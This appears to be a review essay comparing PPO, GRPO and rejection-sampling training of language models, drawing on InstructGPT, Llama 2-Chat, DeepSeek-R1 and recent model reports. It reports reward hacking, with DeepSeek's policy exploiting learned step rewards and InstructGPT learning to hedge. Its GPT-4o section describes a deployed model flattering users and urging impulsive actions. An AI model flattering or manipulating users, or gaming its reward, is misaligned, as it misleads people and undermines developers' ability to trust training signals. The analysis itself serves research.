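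A model trained by selection has little opportunity to memorise when it has hundreds of thousands of problems and fresh answers. Chaudhry's version of selection made four or eight passes over answers to at most 100 puzzles. On a separate set of easy puzzles, it trained on 47 million tokens, nearly four times as many as GRPO, and ended 1.4 points below the untrained model. More training on the same answers would probably not have closed the gap.

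Chaudhry gave GRPO and selection the same number of sampled answers on the easy and mixed sets, where GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points. The largest gap, 10.9 points, was on the 73 selected puzzles, where GRPO had 19,200 answers and selection had 14,016. The extra answers are unlikely to explain much of that gap, since the gaps on the other two sets were similar. Training tokens and optimiser steps were not equal, and are hard to match because selection discards wrong answers and reuses the rest.

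Unequal tuning doesn't explain GRPO's lead either. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for selection on each set of puzzles, but used a single published recipe for GRPO. GRPO was also at a disadvantage because its answers were longer and more often hit the token limit, which counted as a failure. It still led by at least 6.0 points when every cut-off answer from selection was counted as correct and every one from GRPO as wrong. On harder puzzles outside the training range, GRPO hit the limit too often for a reliable comparison.

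In Carrino and colleagues' study, the large gap comes from one very small model that collapsed. The 1.3-point gap for the 1.5-billion-parameter model depends heavily on which tests are included. RAFT did better than GRPO on a competition set that appears to have only 40 problems, since its scores move in steps of 2.5 points. Without that set, GRPO leads by 2.9 points.

The studies with learned rewards agree that simple policy gradients did well, but they disagree on whether selection is better than PPO on chat. Ahmadian and colleagues found that selection did much better than PPO with Llama, largely because PPO's answers with that model were so short. Spangher and colleagues tuned both methods with a grid search and found that they performed about equally well. Neither group had people compare the answers.

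### Whether training widens or sharpens

A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training may raise its success rate to 70% per attempt, which makes the model far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. Researchers call this kind of improvement sharpening. Training would widen the model's abilities if it let the model solve problems it had practically no chance of solving before.

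Chaudhry's results look like sharpening, in which training makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve. GRPO raised the average success rate per attempt from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. With 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the base model solved 98.0%, the GRPO policies 95.7% to 96.7%, and the policies trained by one round of selection 94.0% to 96.3%. But the base model left only two puzzles unsolved, so this test could hardly have detected any increase in the range of puzzles a model could solve.

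Some of the sharpening may come from learning to finish and format answers properly rather than from better reasoning. Selection raised the success rate per attempt to between 51.2% and 54.4%, while a control run of GRPO that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%. Selection's entire improvement could therefore come from better finishing and formatting. GRPO trained on correctness did much better than the control.

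Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a toy model in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* to explain how training could even narrow what a policy can solve. Suppose one method works on 80% of one type of question and another works on 30%, including a few where the first fails. The policy can't predict which method a question needs, and it uses the first 90% of the time. A policy gradient increases reward by shifting the policy towards the first method. Selection does the same, because the first method produces 96% of the correct answers in the first round and 98% in the second. Eventually the policy stops using the second method and can't solve the questions that need it, however many attempts it gets.

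Bu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty. In their model, adding the penalty or dropping easy questions helps preserve rare methods. They caution that their model leaves out much of the complexity of large models. If the result carries over to large models, narrowing depends less on whether training uses a policy gradient or selection than on the choice of prompts and the strength of the penalty.

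Policy gradients and selection may still reduce the diversity of a model's answers at different speeds. Chaudhry cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which training only on correct answers improved accuracy on one attempt but reduced it over many attempts, which fits the rapid loss of entropy in RAFT++. In the same work, training only on wrong answers often matched GRPO, but Samineni and colleagues' models learned nothing from wrong answers alone on a task where they initially almost never succeeded.

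There is less evidence about PPO itself. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on a card game and tested it with changed card values. Its accuracy peaked at 17.5% early in supervised training and fell to 9.0% by the end, and PPO then brought it back to 15.4%. They conclude that PPO restores lost skills and does not create new ones. The study is weak evidence about how PPO compares with selection, because its supervised stage didn't use selected samples and the preprint still contains its authors' notes to themselves.

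Open-ended chat prompts have no solved problems to count, so the closest equivalent is how varied the answers are. Ahmadian and colleagues measured the variety of word pairs in their Llama chat models' answers. With four answers per prompt, RLOO and RAFT both scored 0.43. With two, RLOO scored 0.44 and RAFT scored 0.47. PPO scored 0.60, but its answers were only about a quarter as long, and shorter texts repeat word pairs less.

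## What developers report about deployed chat models

The two controlled comparisons on learned rewards used AI judges and models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Developers of deployed chat models train much larger models and pay people to judge the answers, and users may later find faults that testing didn't reveal. But developers usually describe the recipe they chose and give little evidence about the alternatives.

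### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. OpenAI trained all three policies against one 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the critic started as a copy of that model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have been more accurate, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic.

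PPO ran for 500 iterations with batches of 512 answers, or 256,000 answers in total, and β was set to 0.02. The prompts were about 31,000 requests from OpenAI's customers, so the policy answered each one about eight times. For the largest model, this stage took about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% as much as pretraining GPT-3.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and even the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Those figures include the benefit of the demonstrations. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model is a better guide to what PPO added. Selection with the same reward model might also have beaten the supervised model, so this result supports training on a learned reward more than PPO in particular. A second group of labellers,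 who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences.

PPO also made the models worse at some older tasks. Ouyang and colleagues countered this by adding ordinary pretraining to each update, which changes the objective to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big],$$

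where $z$ is a piece of pretraining text and γ is 27.8. Training used eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, or about 2 million in total. The table shows the largest models' scores when the prompt included a few solved examples. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining |
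|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

(The supervised model in the table is not the one from which PPO started, so the middle columns are not an exact before and after.)

The pretraining mix recovered most of the losses and had little effect on labellers' preferences. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest model gave true and informative answers less often with the mix (69%) than without it (75%). GPT-3 did so 25% of the time.

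A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining term. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β as high as 2, a hundred times the usual value, and measured drift from the original GPT-3 model. SQuAD and DROP scores still did not recover fully, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term trains the declining skills directly.

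They also asked labellers to rate policies trained with different values of β. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. Few other tests of the KL penalty on a chat model have used human judges. The result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked much like early stopping, because the policy with β at 0 may have trained for too long.

InstructGPT learned an unwanted habit of hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, so the reward model learned to score hedging highly and PPO trained the policy to hedge. Selecting the samples that this reward model scored highest would have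 favoured the same answers.

### Llama 2-Chat: selection first, then PPO

Meta used both methods on the same family of models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, each following roughly the same cycle:

1. Annotators compare answers from recent versions of the model.
2. The developers retrain the reward models with the new comparisons.
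3. A round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning produces the next version.

The developers used selection alone up to the fourth version. After that, they ran PPO on the checkpoint that selection produced, then sampled again from the result.

Training the third version only on selected samples from the second made it better overall but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Each version started again from the base model, which may have made such losses more likely, since skills that were rare in the latest selected answers were unlikely to carry over. The developers then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved the model, but give no figures.

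The best sampling temperature also changed during training. For a version that had already been through RLHF, the highest-scoring answer among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. A developer who tunes the temperature only once, on the supervised model, may get too little variety in later rounds. Repeated answers to the same factual question became more alike, while answers to creative prompts stayed varied.

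Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for selection. The smaller models trained on its chosen answers, so their selection stage was off-policy from the start. This reduces the amount of sampling and gives a small model better answers to imitate than it could write itself, as Dong and colleagues found on a smaller scale. Touvron and colleagues left the effect of this transfer for later study.

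PPO, in contrast, trained each model on its own answers. Training ran for 200 to 400 iterations, and the developers used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Each iteration used 512 answers, with one gradient step on each mini-batch of 64. An iteration on the largest model took about 330 seconds, so a full run took 18 to 37 hours. At first, the software that split the model across GPUs made sampling about 20 times slower. The developers solved this by assembling a full copy of the weights on each machine before sampling.

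### Two reward models and one score

Annotators supplied more than 1.4 million comparisons, some about helpfulness and others about safety. The two can conflict, since detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asks for them but unsafe. Touvron and colleagues therefore trained a separate reward model for each.

Annotators also marked how much better the chosen answer was, and the loss used this through a margin $m$:

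$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin keeps training pushing the two scores apart when the annotator saw a clear difference. On held-out comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63% of the time and the safety model 65%. For pairs with a "significantly better" answer, agreement rose to 81% for the helpfulness model and 94% for the safety model. For pairs with a negligible difference, agreement was about 55% for both.

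PPO needs a single reward, and the developers combined the two scores with a rule instead of a weighted sum:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is flagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. If an answer to an ordinary cooking question scores 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, the combined score is 0.9. If its safety score were 0.10, the combined score would be 0.10, however helpful the answer was. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it.

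The developers then converted the combined score $R_c$ to $\log \frac{R_c}{1-R_c}$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1, and whitened the results. On unflagged prompts, the rule for combining scores makes the reward jump at the safety threshold. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets 2.2 before whitening if its safety score is 0.16, but −1.8 if its safety score is 0.14. Training therefore strongly rewards the policy for getting above the threshold, but not for raising the safety score further. On flagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so a higher safety score always earns a higher reward.

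The KL coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. If whitening gives the rewards a standard deviation of 1, the largest model's penalty for a drift of 50 nats is only a quarter of a standard deviation. Touvron and colleagues say that the penalty helped stability and reduced reward hacking, but with a penalty this weak, the short runs and early stopping probably limited drift as well.

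### How each version performed

The developers used the latest reward models to choose among candidates for each version and saved human evaluation for major versions. To guard against over-optimisation, they also checked candidates with a more general reward model trained on public comparisons. Its scores never diverged from those of the latest reward models, and the developers suspect that regularly retraining the reward models helped.

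According to its developers' own reward models, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version, before they had used PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, its lead was smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters saw hardly any difference between the two models in helpfulness. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters each, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

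This history shows that selection alone can improve a large chat model substantially, and that its developers still thought PPO worth adding. It doesn't show which method is better, because PPO came last and so had the strongest starting policy and the best reward models. The smaller models also switched from training on another model's samples to training on their own when PPO began. Comparing the final checkpoint before and after PPO would show what the extra training added, but another round of selection might have added as much. A controlled test would start both methods from the same checkpoint, with the same reward model, prompts and computing budget. Touvron and colleagues note that the two methods differ less when selection draws new samples from each updated model.

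### What recent developers name

By 2025, many developers were training on several kinds of reward at once. The clearest statement about an optimiser concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used no learned reward. According to the case study in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the DeepSeek-R1 report of January 2025 describes training the model with GRPO and fixed rules that checked accuracy and format. DeepSeek kept the policy gradient but avoided neural reward models because it found that they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

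That solution isn't available for most chat prompts. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes separate rewards for tasks with and without checkable answers. For tasks without them, it uses a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its judgement. The model compares each answer with a fixed reference, and the estimated probability that the answer is better becomes the reward. Ordinary reward scores have an arbitrary baseline. The comparison avoids this problem if the reference answers the same prompt, although the reward still depends on how good the reference is. The reward model also lowers its confidence score when an answer is too long, which kept answers from growing during training.

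*GLM-5* (2026) describes combining rewards from fixed rules, ordinary reward models and generative reward models. Rules are precise but cover only what a developer can express as a rule. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores are noisier. The developers expect each kind of reward to make up for weaknesses in the others. They also use human-written answers to guide the model's style.

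Wang and colleagues train Nemotron-Cascade in stages with different rewards, starting with the learned one. For the version that can either reason at length or answer directly, they split the prompts in each batch of the learned-reward stage equally between the two modes. All the stages together raised that version's score on ArenaHard, an AI-judged test of chat answers, by 17.9 points, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the later stages.

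| Model | Reward for open-ended answers | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | One reward model | PPO, with pretraining text mixed in |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety | Selection, followed by PPO in the last stage |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | None; fixed rules for accuracy and format | GRPO |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Several signals, including users' ratings | Reinforcement learning; algorithm not disclosed in OpenAI's two accounts |
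| Nemotron-Cascade, 2025 | A reward model | Reinforcement learning |
| Step 3.5 Flash, 2026 | A generative reward model that compares answers with a reference | Reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5, 2026 | Rules, reward models and generative reward models | Reinforcement learning |

The label "reinforcement learning" in the last three rows doesn't mean that the developer kept the algorithm secret, but it can refer to PPO, GRPO or REINFORCE. Readers therefore can't tell from the table whether PPO or GRPO is now more common for learned rewards. The table also isn't a representative sample, since it includes no model trained with DPO. It shows how much the rewards have changed since InstructGPT. Two developers who both use PPO may get very different models if their rewards differ.

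### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

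OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was published on 2 May 2025 and explains the training in more detail.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its information was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable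 answers, so the new signal probably increased the flattery further.

This can happen without any change to the main signal. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan and the model can reply frankly or with praise.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total, ratings weighted 0.5 | Total, ratings weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

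The main signal scores the frank answer higher in both cases. With the larger weight on user ratings, the flattering answer has the higher total score. PPO would then make the flattering answer more likely, and best-of-two selection would choose it for training.

OpenAI doesn't name an optimiser in either account. In the second, it says only that training makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, which is true of PPO, GRPO and several other methods. OpenAI describes a fault in the mix of rewards, so the incident isn't evidence that PPO exploits rewards more than selection does.

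A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Meta's safety threshold prevents this, but a similar limit on flattery would need a reliable measure of flattery, and OpenAI's launch tests did not include one. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. A bias towards agreeable answers could therefore raise both the reward in training and the trial results.

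Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they had not been looking specifically for flattery. OpenAI chose the positive figures over their impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely or user trials looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to change how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more. Almost all of these changes concern rewards and testing, though OpenAI also mentioned refining "core training techniques" in its first account, without giving details.

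### What a developer's account is good for

InstructGPT showed that PPO can work on a model with 175 billion parameters, and the GPT-4o update showed that a model trained on a flawed reward can pass a large company's tests and be released to the public. One case is enough to prove that each of these is possible, but academic experiments on small models cannot prove either.

A developer's choice of method is weaker evidence that the method is best, because it also depends on the software, computing budget and experience the developer already has. Touvron and colleagues write that many of their team initially preferred supervised annotation and considered reinforcement learning unstable. They came to find it highly effective, especially given its cost and speed, but they use the term to include selection as well as PPO.

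Developers also write most of the tests they use to judge their own models. Touvron and colleagues warn that their safety comparison probably favours Llama 2-Chat, because the raters applied Meta's content standards. OpenAI wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's labellers, but changed the top priority from helpfulness during training to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests.

Most accounts leave out what failed. The DeepSeek-R1 report is an exception, which is partly why *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* uses it as a case study. DeepSeek tried reward models that score each step of an argument, but abandoned them because steps are hard to define and judge, and because the policy learned to exploit the learned scores. It also tried to improve the model through search, but could not train a good enough value model to guide the search. If more developers published such failures,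 outsiders could tell whether a method is missing because it failed a fair test or because it was never fairly tested.
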